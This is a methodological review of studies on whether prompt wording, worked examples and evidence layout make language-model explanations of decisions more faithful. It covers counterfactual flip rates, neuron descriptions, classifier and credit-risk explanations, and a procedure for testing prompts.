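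Few-shot examples also greatly reduced the difference in occlusion area between Claude's wrong and correct decisions. The area was 0.47 larger for wrong decisions under the zero-shot prompt, but only 0.09 larger under the few-shot prompt. Teofili and colleagues interpret a larger area as a sign of a less faithful explanation. That interpretation is doubtful if they still measured performance against the correct labels. Performance on wrong decisions would then start at zero and rise only when removing a feature corrected a mistake, so an explanation that correctly identified the cause of the mistake would produce a larger area and seem less faithful.

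Every reply contained both feature scores and a counterfactual, so Teofili and colleagues could also check whether the two agreed. They calculated the share of the total feature score that fell on the fields the counterfactual had changed. For Llama, this share was 6 percent with the zero-shot prompt, 20 percent with chain-of-thought and 34 percent with examples. With the zero-shot prompt, then, Llama gave high scores to some fields but changed others to reverse its answer. Examples made its two explanations more consistent, but most of the score still fell on fields that the counterfactual had left unchanged.

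### When the prompt changes the decision

Each of the three prompts produced both the decision and the explanation in a single reply, so some of the differences in ranking may come from different decisions. Teofili and colleagues report accuracy for each model but not for each prompt, so their figures don't show how often the decision changed.

The paper also doesn't specify which prompt the models received when they judged the altered records. If each model got the prompt that had produced its explanation, the check would be fair to each prompt separately, but it would compare decisions made under three different prompts, and those made under one prompt might be easier to explain. If the models always got the zero-shot prompt, the engineered prompts would be at a disadvantage, because their explanations would be checked under a different prompt from the one that produced them.

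Adding examples to a prompt can make a model's explanations more faithful by moving its decisions towards them. Suppose an employer adds ten examples to the screening prompt, all of them rejections explained by a missing qualification. The model may start to judge applicants mainly by their qualifications, and it will also cite qualifications in its explanations. The employer may be content with that, but the biologist can't learn from the new explanations why the old prompt led to a "no".

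A tester can avoid these problems by recording the decision under one fixed prompt and then varying only the request that follows.

### Changing only the request for an explanation

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, published in September 2026, comes close to this design. The researchers asked ten open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to judge whether one text follows from another. In the prompts the paper prints, the model receives the same plain question before and after the edit, so a change in the flip rate reflects a change in the edits.

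The researchers compared three ways of asking for a counterfactual. In the baseline, they used a separate prompt to tell the model how the text had been classified and ask for a minimal edit that would make "the classifier" give the opposite label. In the chat-history condition, they made the request after the decision, in the same conversation. In the rationale-guided condition, the model first listed the words that had caused the label and then changed only a minimal set of them.

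In the paper's example, a review calls a film dull and predictable and says it "failed to engage the audience". Under the baseline prompt, the model rewrites nearly everything after "The movie was". Under the rationale-guided prompt, it lists "dull, predictable, failed, engage" and keeps the end of the sentence, so the film now "managed to engage the audience".

In the chat-history condition, the earlier conversation is in the model's context while it writes the edit. According to the description of the method, only the decision and the edit take place in that conversation, so this condition differs from the leaked history that distorts a self-consistency check. It is also the condition closest to ordinary use, where an applicant asks why right after being turned down, in the same chat. The baseline prompt doesn't tell the model that the decision was its own.

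Chat history gave the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The appendix lists every result, and averaging over all 20 gives these figures:

| Request | Flip rate | Closeness to the original | Edits within human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.8% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Chat history | 65.4% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Rationale-guided | 62.9% | 0.80 | 46% |

Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer text. The last column shows how many of the model's edits fell on passages that people marked as evidence for the correct label.

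The rationale-guided prompt did best on closeness and on human-marked evidence, each in 15 of the 20 combinations. The paper describes its explanations as less faithful, but that depends on the comparison. They flipped the answer less often than the chat-history edits did, by 2.5 points on average. Against the baseline they did slightly better on average, with a higher flip rate in 11 combinations and a lower one in 9. The losses include every Qwen model with 14 billion parameters or more, on both tasks. The film reviews show how widely the models differed:

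| Model | Baseline | Chat history | Rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

The rationale-guided prompt raises Llama 3.1 8B's result by nearly 14 points but lowers Qwen 2.5 72B's by 11. The effect of an engineered prompt on one model is therefore poor evidence of its effect on another.

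The researchers think the rationale-guided prompt steers a model towards words that look like evidence, so its edits reflect the prompt's structure more than the decision. That may be right, but the prompt also restricts edits to the listed words, and smaller edits usually flip fewer answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B on film reviews, closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89 while the flip rate fell. Edit size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B also made smaller edits but its flip rate rose. Giving the baseline prompt the same limit on edits would separate the two effects.

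The engineered prompt most reliably improved plausibility. Its edits looked more like the ones a person would make, whether or not they flipped more answers. A reviewer who judged the prompts by reading the explanations would probably have chosen it.

Model size mattered more than the prompt. After adjustment for task, model family and prompt, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate (95 percent interval 9 to 15), whereas the best and worst prompts differed by 3.6 points. On film reviews, Llama's average flip rate rose from 4 percent with 1 billion parameters to 89 percent with 70 billion.

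That rate can't continue for long, because a flip rate can't exceed 100 percent. Between Qwen's 32-billion and 72-billion versions, the baseline flip rate rose by 2 points on film reviews and fell by 1 on text pairs. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern with their simulatability measure, on which explanations improved with each increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. They suggest that size stops predicting faithfulness past a modest level of capability. An employer who already uses a large commercial model therefore has little reason to expect better explanations just from moving to a bigger one.

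### An early case for task-specific prompts

The idea that counterfactual requests need a task-specific prompt dates back to at least 2024. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested three small models on two tasks, using nearly the same zero-shot request for both. The models classified 200 film review excerpts as positive or negative, and assigned 200 food recall notices to one of six hazard types. The models then had to change as few words as possible in each text so that their own answer would be different.

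| Model | Flip rate, film reviews | Flip rate, food recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 39% | 11% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 95% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 29% |

Randl and colleagues read the failed edits and found that the models had often identified the right word but edited it incorrectly. The Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold type instead of replacing it. Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the answer stayed the same.

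Randl and colleagues concluded that tuning the prompt is essential for counterfactuals, and suggested naming the class that the edited text should belong to. The E. coli example makes this plausible, since a model that has to produce a chemical hazard can't swap one bacterium for another. But they did not test this suggestion, and they note that they did not study how different prompts affect the quality of explanations. Their evidence shows that the same request can work well for one task and badly for another, and gives a possible reason, but it doesn't show that a better prompt would have raised the low flip rates.

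Later studies have not settled the question either. The September 2026 study named the target label, but both of its tasks had only two possible answers, so the target would have been clear anyway. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues named a target number for edited maths problems, some models still failed most of the time. Naming the target makes clear which answer the edit should produce, but the model still has to predict how it will answer the edited text.

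### Examples and answer order in medical questions

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, studied worked examples and prompting strategies in a medical setting. They used questions from the US medical licensing exam and questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. They changed a concept in each question, such as a symptom, instead of a single word, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. Their score is the correlation between these shifts and the importance that the explanation gives each concept. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and a negative score means the explanation emphasises the wrong concepts.

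What McMillan and colleagues call "0-shot" is not a plain request in the sense used here. Their prompt tells the model to put its thinking into words and adds "Let's think step by step", so it is a chain-of-thought prompt without examples. The prompt closest to an applicant's question asks for the answer first and the explanation second, but it contains three worked examples, so it is best compared with the three-example version of the step-by-step prompt. On the medical questions, the scores were:

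| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no examples | 0.169 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| Step by step, 3 examples | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.143 |
| Step by step, 10 examples | 0.206 | 0.153 | 0.282 |
| Answer first, 3 examples | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.418 |

The scores McMillan and colleagues report are too uncertain to support their conclusion that the number and quality of examples significantly affect faithfulness. Each score comes from only 20 questions, and most of the 90 percent intervals extend about 0.3 above and below the score. For GPT-4.1-mini, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.47 without examples and from −0.09 to 0.50 with ten. Because every prompt used the same questions, comparing results question by question might reveal a difference that can't be seen in the separate intervals, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

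The accuracy figures are more informative because they show that the prompt changed the decisions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 94 percent of the medical questions correctly with the step-by-step prompt and three examples, and 79 percent when it had to answer first. At least 15 percent of its answers must have changed, so the two faithfulness scores measure explanations of partly different decisions. A hospital that switched to the answer-first prompt to get explanations after the answers could lose accuracy without learning anything about the model's earlier decisions.

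On the stereotype questions, all three models scored lower with the answer-first prompt than with the three-example step-by-step prompt. Llama 3 70B had the largest drop, from 0.692 to 0.530. The intervals again overlap widely, so this is at most a hint that explanations written after the answer are less faithful.

### Where the explanations in the examples come from

Madsen and colleagues rejected few-shot prompts because these need example explanations, and no person can write ones that are true of the model. For example, a recruiter can explain why an application should be rejected, but doesn't know why the model rejected it.

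None of the studies that used examples has answered this objection. Teofili and colleagues don't state who or what produced the explanations in their ten examples, or whether anyone tested them. McMillan and colleagues had the models write their own example explanations, which ensures that the explanations came from the right model but not that they were faithful. If a model's explanations tend to leave something out, the examples it writes will tend to leave it out too.

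One of GPT-4.1-mini's examples shows the risk. Two men, Jamal Branch and Alan Wang, approach the narrator. Branch looks around and scratches his head, while Wang seems to know where he is going, and the question is who was asking for directions. GPT-4.1-mini picks Branch and cites the men's behavior. The question comes from a set designed to detect stereotypes, so the names may also have influenced the answer. If they did, the example teaches the model to leave the names out of its explanation.

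McMillan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3 70B use each other's examples. The score fell in three of four cases, by 0.02 to 0.08, and rose by 0.09 in the fourth. The intervals are so wide that all four differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that models explain themselves more faithfully when given examples that reflect their own reasoning.

The objection is strongest for free-text explanations, because nobody can reliably establish that an example is true. For counterfactuals, a tester can collect edits for a few dozen applications, submit each edited application in a new session, and use only the edits that change the answer. For feature attributions, the tester can make repeated edits to find which features affected each decision, then use those features as the example explanation. Both kinds of example would then have passed the same checks used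 on the explanations they are meant to improve.

Tested examples can still lead a model to cite the same feature every time, so the tester should choose examples whose answers depend on different features. Most of the tested examples are also likely to be easy cases, because those are the ones where the model's edits succeed. A new version of the model may produce its answers differently, so the examples need testing again after every update.

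Even with tested examples, better scores don't show that the model has learned to report its own reasons. It may have learned only the format, or which features usually matter in that kind of record. With the fictional books, for instance, if the ten examples gave the title a high score, ChatGPT-5 could have ranked the title first for every pair and been right most of the time. A useful control is to swap the explanations among the same ten applications and decisions. This keeps the format and typical features but makes the individual explanations wrong. If faithfulness improves just as much, the truth of the examples made no difference. Neither Teofili and colleagues nor McMillan and colleagues report such a control.

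## When the chat model explains another model

Many automated decisions don't come from a chat model. An employer might score applications with a conventional statistical formula and use a chat model only to explain rejections to applicants. The chat model is then an external explainer. It has no direct access to the formula, so its explanation of the biologist's rejection can be based only on the prompt and general knowledge about hiring.

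Mayne and colleagues found that external explanations are slightly less helpful than a model's own. External explanations are also harder to test for prompt sensitivity. Changing the explainer's prompt may present the same evidence differently, such as in a table instead of a paragraph, or it may change the evidence, such as by adding the formula's scores for fifty other applicants. If adding those scores improves the explanations, the reason may be the extra information rather than the way the prompt is written.

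### Describing neurons

A neuron in a language model is a single unit that produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their pipeline, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, works like this:

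1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Take the five excerpts with the highest activations and put them in GPT-4's prompt as a list, with each token followed by its activation.
3. Ask GPT-4 for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give the description to a simulator (also GPT-4), which predicts the neuron's activations on new excerpts.
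5. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

As with simulatability, a description scores well if it helps an observer predict what the neuron will do. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised its description, which gave it new evidence as well as a second attempt. OpenAI also warns that even a high-scoring description captures only a correlation, so it could fail on unusual text, and that it doesn't cover how the neuron affects the rest of the model.

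Lee and colleagues kept the pipeline and changed only the layout of the evidence in the explainer's prompt. The original layout, a list of tokens and numbers, is hard to read and uses about four times as many tokens as the text itself. They compared it with four alternatives.

| Prompt | What the explainer sees | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Every token with its activation | 2,338 |
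| Summary | The plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 |
| Highlight | The text with brackets around the most active tokens | 886 |
| Highlight and summary | The brackets and the list | 1,032 |
| Highlight, summary and values | The brackets and the list, with activations for the listed tokens | 1,360 |

All five prompts contained the same worked examples, reformatted to fit each one. The study therefore compares few-shot prompts with each other and has no zero-shot baseline.

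| Prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1718 | 0.1745 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.2123 | 0.1742 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 0.1893 | 0.1737 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 0.2065 | 0.1681 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 0.1974 | 0.1715 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the Summary prompt raised the score by almost a quarter, and all four new layouts did significantly better than the original. With GPT-4, no layout differed significantly from the others.

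The GPT-3.5 results also show the effects of layout and content separately. Lee and colleagues consider the longest of their four prompts to contain the same information as the original, so its gain of 0.026 comes from a more readable layout. The Summary prompt, which leaves out the activation values, gained a further 0.015. GPT-3.5 wrote better descriptions with less evidence, perhaps because too much complexity hurt its performance, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

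The finding that layout made no difference to GPT-4 is less secure than it looks in the table. Lee and colleagues couldn't use GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. With this simulator, GPT-3.5 with the Summary prompt scored higher than GPT-4 with any prompt, but human raters scored the two explainers about equally. The explainers worked on different samples of neurons, which may account for some of the conflict, but the simulator may also have been too weak to make use of GPT-4's better descriptions. The human ratings also left little room for improvement, because GPT-4 already averaged 4.37 on a scale of 1 to 5 with the original prompt.

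The raters were five of the paper's authors. They checked each description against a display of the neuron's activations without knowing which prompt had produced it, but independent raters would have been more convincing because the authors had designed four of the five prompts. The most objective test used 19 artificial neurons with known correct descriptions. The Summary prompt raised similarity to the correct description from 0.842 to 0.850 with GPT-3.5 and from 0.856 to 0.866 with GPT-4, gains small enough to be chance. The clearest benefit for GPT-4 was lower cost, since the Summary prompt cut the length by 59 percent with no measurable loss.

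Researchers now often describe the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of narrower signals. Recent prompts look more like the highlighted layouts than the original list. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as the explainer and gave it 32-token passages with the most active span marked and the activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also marks the strongest tokens. It adds the text the model was originally processing and the tokens that the signal makes more or less likely, with instructions to use both more cautiously than the activating passages, which are the main evidence. These instructions affect the description because the sources can support different descriptions.

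Adding evidence can help even when the layout is already readable. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes neurons in a model that processes both images and text. In early results, including heatmaps of the model's attention in the explainer's prompt typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) also shows the explainer which words a neuron's output is associated with, which addresses one of the gaps OpenAI identified. *SAGE* (2025) argues that descriptions written in a single pass often lack empirical validation, so it has an agent test several candidate descriptions on the model and refine them.

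Choosing a prompt by its simulation score alone is risky. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores to the whole sample. The top 10% were barely better at identifying text that activated the neuron, and they were worse on purity, which is high when only the described concept activates the neuron strongly. A description can therefore score well while missing other things the neuron responds to.

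A description can also sound right but be too broad. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, the signal responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but the description is just "belt". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on another signal, which had a published description linking it to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the signal at all.

The design of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) would suit a comparison of prompts. Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B each write descriptions and test the other's descriptions on articles that weren't used as evidence for them. Some test passages are near misses, which activate a similar signal but not the one described, and an overly broad description would tend to fail on these.

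### Explaining classifiers

The employer's scoring formula is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, mostly used GPT-4 to explain such models. The classifiers were logistic regressions and neural networks that predicted, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend or a borrower would default. They tried three ways of giving GPT-4 its evidence:

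- **Nearby cases.** The prompt lists 16 slightly altered versions of the input with the classifier's output for each, then asks which features matter most and tells GPT-4 to think about the question.
- **Nearby cases with a procedure.** The evidence is the same, but GPT-4 has to rate each feature from 0 to 100 and insert it into a running ranking.
- **Example explanations.** The prompt contains other inputs, the classifier's outputs, and rankings from a conventional attribution method. GPT-4 then ranks the features for a new input.

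All three are engineered prompts. The nearby cases are examples of the classifier's inputs and outputs, with no worked explanations, and they are GPT-4's only evidence about the classifier. The features appeared only as letters, so GPT-4 couldn't rely on general knowledge about crime or credit.

For logistic regression, Kroeger and colleagues compared GPT-4's top features with those that had the largest coefficients, the weights in the formula. On the recidivism data, GPT-4 scored 0.76 for agreement when the prompt gave it nearby cases and a procedure, compared with 0.31 for random rankings and 1.00 for LIME. This was a respectable result, given that GPT-4 had 16 nearby cases and LIME had 1,000.

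Across the datasets, the procedure improved agreement on the top features by about 7 percent and on their exact positions by about 16 percent. When the classifier judged the sentiment of reviews, the procedure did better than the simpler prompt on one dataset and worse on two, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

One failure suggests that an arbitrary detail of the prompt can affect an explanation. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 identified the most important feature in only 1 percent of cases on the recidivism data, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 listing features in alphabetical order when they seemed about equally important. If that's right, relabelling the features would have changed the result even though the classifier stayed the same. Testers should therefore assign the labels at random for each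 case.

GPT-4's explanations were also significantly more faithful when the prompt gave the changes in each feature and in the output instead of the altered values, so GPT-4 didn't have to do the subtraction. This qualifies the neuron results, where layout seemed to make no difference for GPT-4. Removing the background description of the classifier had no significant effect. Adding many more nearby cases gave GPT-4 more evidence but made its explanations worse and left fewer usable replies. The paper contradicts itself on chain-of-thought prompting for the income data, where the text reports better results without it and a caption reports better results with it.

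With example explanations, GPT-4 largely reproduced whatever method had supplied them. These are the agreement scores for logistic regression on the recidivism data:

| Source of the example explanations | The method itself | GPT-4 after seeing its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| LIME | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Gradient × input | 0.689 | 0.690 |
| SHAP | 0.670 | 0.666 |

In a logistic regression, the gradients rank the features in the same order for every input because the coefficients are fixed. GPT-4 therefore only had to repeat the ranking in its examples to get the near-perfect scores in the first row.

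### Two examples in a credit-risk prompt

Geng, Liu and colleagues compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026). They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict default on 39,239 loans from 24 features. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the four features that had contributed most to each of 500 predictions.

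The zero-shot prompt contained the borrower's details, the predicted probability of default and an instruction to act as an expert credit-risk analyst. The few-shot prompt added the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data, each with the correct top four features. For the logistic regression, "correct" meant the features with the largest products of coefficient and value. For XGBoost, it meant the features ranked highest by SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features relative to a baseline. The table shows the average share of the four features that matched the correct ones.

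| Explainer | Logistic regression, zero-shot | Logistic regression, few-shot | XGBoost, zero-shot | XGBoost, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would match 16.7 percent on average. With the zero-shot prompt, Claude and Gemini scored lower than that on the logistic regression, so they must have systematically preferred other features. Geng and colleagues think zero-shot explanations rely on general ideas about credit risk. The models had little else to go on, because the prompt's only information about the classifier was a single probability, and no explainer could work out 24 coefficients from that. The low scores reflect the lack of evidence in the prompt and don't measure how well these models would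 explain a classifier whose behaviour they could observe.

The examples helped in all six comparisons, one of the clearest advantages for few-shot prompts in the research. It's much less clear that the models learned to explain individual predictions. Together, the two examples for the logistic regression list only seven different features. If the correct four always came from those seven, picking four of them at random would match 57 percent on average, more than any model achieved. The correct features won't always come from those seven, but six of them are the top six in a ranking that the paper presents as representative.

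Geng and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to give every borrower the same four features, chosen as the most common in the training data. Without it, the gain could come from learning which features usually rank highest, much as ChatGPT-5 might have learned to put the title first for every fictional book. This would also fit the smaller gains for GPT-4-turbo and Claude on XGBoost, whose most important features vary more from borrower to borrower.

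The length of the requested list also mattered. When GPT-4-turbo had to rank all 24 features of the logistic regression with the zero-shot prompt, its first five matched 39.2 percent of the correct five. When it had to name only four, it matched 19.9 percent. Chance accounts for only about four points of the difference. Gemini couldn't rank all 24 features and often returned just one or two.

In a separate test, the prompt contained the correct ranking and an instruction to copy it. Across 3,000 replies, the only error was that Claude once wrote the feature name "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". So the models can reliably pass on a ranking they are given. The test covered only lists of names, and a model that turns the same ranking into prose could still add a false reason or get the direction of an effect wrong.

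### Why agreement is not proof of faithfulness

Both classifier studies compare the chat model's explanation with a conventional one, but they use different standards. Kroeger and colleagues rank the features of a logistic regression by coefficient, which measures how much the score changes when a feature changes. Geng and colleagues multiply each coefficient by the borrower's value for that feature, which measures how much the feature adds to that borrower's score.

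The two can disagree completely. Suppose the employer's formula is:

score = −3 + 1.5 × (relevant degree) + 0.2 × (years of experience)

An applicant gets an interview if the score is above zero. The biologist has ten years of experience and no relevant degree, so the score is −3 + 0 + 2, or −1, and the answer is "no". Experience ranks first by contribution, with 2 points, and the degree ranks last, with 0, although the degree has the largest coefficient. Getting the degree would raise the score to 0.5 and change the decision, while another year of experience would not change it. An explainer that cited the missing degree would give useful and accurate advice but would fail a comparison with the contribution ranking.

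This also happens outside the invented formula. For a logistic regression, the gradient × input method ranks features in essentially the same way as Geng and colleagues' standard. When Kroeger and colleagues tested the method on their own credit data, it scored only 0.21 for agreement with the coefficients, as did SHAP. An explanation could therefore match one accepted method perfectly and score very poorly by another. Geng and colleagues caution that agreement with attribution methods doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

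A more direct test is to change the features the explanation cites and run the classifier again. Kroeger and colleagues did this for their neural networks by making small random changes to the top features and measuring how much the predicted probability shifted. On the recidivism data, it shifted by 0.146 for the features GPT-4 chose using nearby cases and a procedure, compared with 0.149 for LIME, 0.122 for SHAP and 0.092 for random features.

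This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement alone, but the test favours some methods over others. Its random changes were the same size as those that produced the nearby cases in GPT-4's prompt, so GPT-4 had already seen the kind of change being tested. SHAP isn't designed to measure the effect of small changes. A rejected applicant may also need to know the effect of a much larger change, such as a new degree, and the effect of a tiny change may not predict it well.

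### Explaining an agent's actions

An external explainer can also describe the behaviour of an agent, a system that acts in steps, such as a robot. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, mainly studied a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Their method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then gives the chat model the rules along the branch that leads to the current action. For comparison, they gave the chat model either a sample of the agent's past situations and actions or no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current case.

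The evidence mattered most when an action fitted two strategies. An engineer moving east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. When the agent's strategy was to explore first, GPT-4 identified it in 18 of 20 ambiguous cases with the decision rules, and in none with either of the other prompts. GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent in a rescue task would put rescue first. When that assumption was correct, it identified the strategy in 14 of 20 cases without any evidence about the agent's behaviour. Testing only the rescue strategy might therefore have suggested that GPT-4 understood the agent fairly well.

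The past actions contained information about the strategy, but GPT-4 failed to use it, so an external explainer may need its evidence summarized first. However, the explanation then describes the decision tree. If the tree imitates the agent badly, the explanation will be wrong about the agent even if it follows the tree's rules exactly. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process.

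Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the prompt's format mattered. They applied two changes from FormatSpread, a method for varying a prompt's layout, and generated new explanations from the decision rules. GPT-4o then ranked the explanations from the three prompts again. Those based on decision rules still came first in most settings, with only slight losses. The researchers conclude that their approach is fairly insensitive to prompt format.

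The judge received a correct explanation generated from the agent's real strategy and goal, so it didn't have to rely on how convincing the other explanations sounded. But the judge only ranked those explanations against each other. If a new format cut the accuracy of the rule-based explanations from 90 to 70 percent, they would still easily outrank explanations that were almost always wrong. The ranking would barely change, although many more users would get a false account of the agent.

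The test also involved only two changes, both to the format, and Zhang and colleagues' prompts all included worked examples, so it doesn't show what would happen if a user reworded the request or removed the examples. They did not report repeating their manual accuracy checks or their study with 29 participants under the new formats. Those participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, so they probably wouldn't have noticed if a format change had introduced more. Repeating the manual check on the same ambiguous cases would show how many explanations switched from the right strategy to the wrong one.

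## Running the test and reading the numbers

Suppose a tester wants to know whether worked examples lead the screening model to explain its rejections more faithfully than a plain request does. The procedure below uses counterfactual explanations and the flip rate, but it also works for the other measures. The tester makes most of the decisions before the first run, because someone who has seen the results can easily pick the rule that favours a preferred prompt.

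1. State the claim. Name the model version, the form of explanation and the measure, then set the lowest acceptable flip rate and the smallest gain worth having. An example is "Ten worked examples raise the flip rate of one-field edits by at least five points over a plain request."
2. Write the zero-shot baseline in words an applicant might use, with the same edit limit and feature names as the other prompts.
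3. Sample rewordings and engineered prompts. Write several wordings of the plain request and of each engineered prompt, and have a person confirm that the wordings of each prompt ask for the same thing.
4. Freeze the answering prompt. Record one decision for each application, and use the same decision prompt in every later check.
5. Repeat each prompt at least three times on every application, at the temperature that users will get.
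6. Check every edited application in a new session. Submit the unedited applications again too, to find out how often the decision changes by itself.
7. Count refusals and unusable outputs as failures in the main result, and report how many there were.
8. Choose the best prompt on one half of the applications and report its result on the other half. Make the split at random before the first run.

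Unusable outputs can be common. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025), about 30 percent of the responses from StableLM models were void because they did not follow the instructions. As with refusals, dropping such outputs can change which prompt looks better.

### Methods for testing many prompts

Research on testing many prompts has mostly measured whether a model's answers are correct. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, which varies only the layout of a few-shot prompt, such as spacing, capitalization, the punctuation after "Answer" and option numbering. The spread, which is the best score minus the worst, reached 76 accuracy points for LLaMA 2 13B on one task. That was an extreme case. The median spread for GPT-3.5 over 53 tasks was 6.4 points,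 even with 320 formats per task.

FormatSpread tests formats on small batches of questions because running every format on every question would cost too much. It spends half of a fixed budget searching for the best format and half searching for the worst, and tests promising formats more often. The GPT-3.5 search cost less than $10 per task on average.

Later work found that some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts was 28 points when they scored its answers by the probability it gave each option, but 0.5 points when another chat model judged its written answers. FormatSpread's main results also relied on option probabilities, so scoring may account for part of the 76 points. But when people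 checked the answers, only 73 percent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts, so individual results still depended on the prompt.

A program that scores explanations can make mistakes, such as rejecting a good edit because the model put a sentence in front of it. A tester should read a sample of the failures under every prompt before attributing them to the model.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reworded the instruction itself, which they call multi-prompt evaluation. They collected about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks and found that small changes in wording could have opposite effects on closely related models. In a task that asked for a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the accuracy of one version of Flan-T5 from 19 to 81 percent and lowered that of another from 54 to 12 percent.

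They also match the summary figure to its use. The average over wordings suits a developer who wants to know how robust a model is. The best wording suits someone who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and they advise confirming it on new samples. For applications where users see and write prompts, they combine the two:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On this advice, an employer with an "Explain this decision" button needs the confirmed result for the button's prompt. The average is more relevant for applicants who type their own questions. But a public system also has to get the worst wording right, and neither the average nor the combined score includes it.

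Newer models still react to changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray punctuation, extra context and paraphrases to questions from existing tests. In the worst paraphrase condition, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Typos and other changes to words lowered their accuracy by up to 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Results from one kind of change are therefore a poor guide to results from another, so a test for applicants should include the spelling mistakes that applicants make.

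*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the most prompts of these studies. Xie and colleagues took 12,000 instructions, had a chat model write ten variants of each, and had another score all 132,000 responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread of scores across their 11 versions (R² = 0.70). They call this a scaling law of stability.

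Much of that pattern could come from arithmetic. If all 11 versions score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. If one drops to 10, the average falls to 83 and the standard deviation rises to 24, so a single failure lowers the average and increases the spread. Some variants also contain unrelated background, deliberate vagueness or typos, and each got only one response, so the spread mixes the effects of changed meaning, noise and wording. The study doesn't show that an employer can judge stability from a high average score.

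### What carries over to explanations

The designs of these studies are just as useful for testing explanations, including the use of several wordings, a reported range and a confirmation on new cases. However, the studies don't show by how many points a flip rate would change. FormatSpread can work with any measure that gives a single number. Its search treats each case as a success or a failure, which suits a flip rate but would need changes for phi or Kendall's tau, because these are calculated from a whole set of cases.

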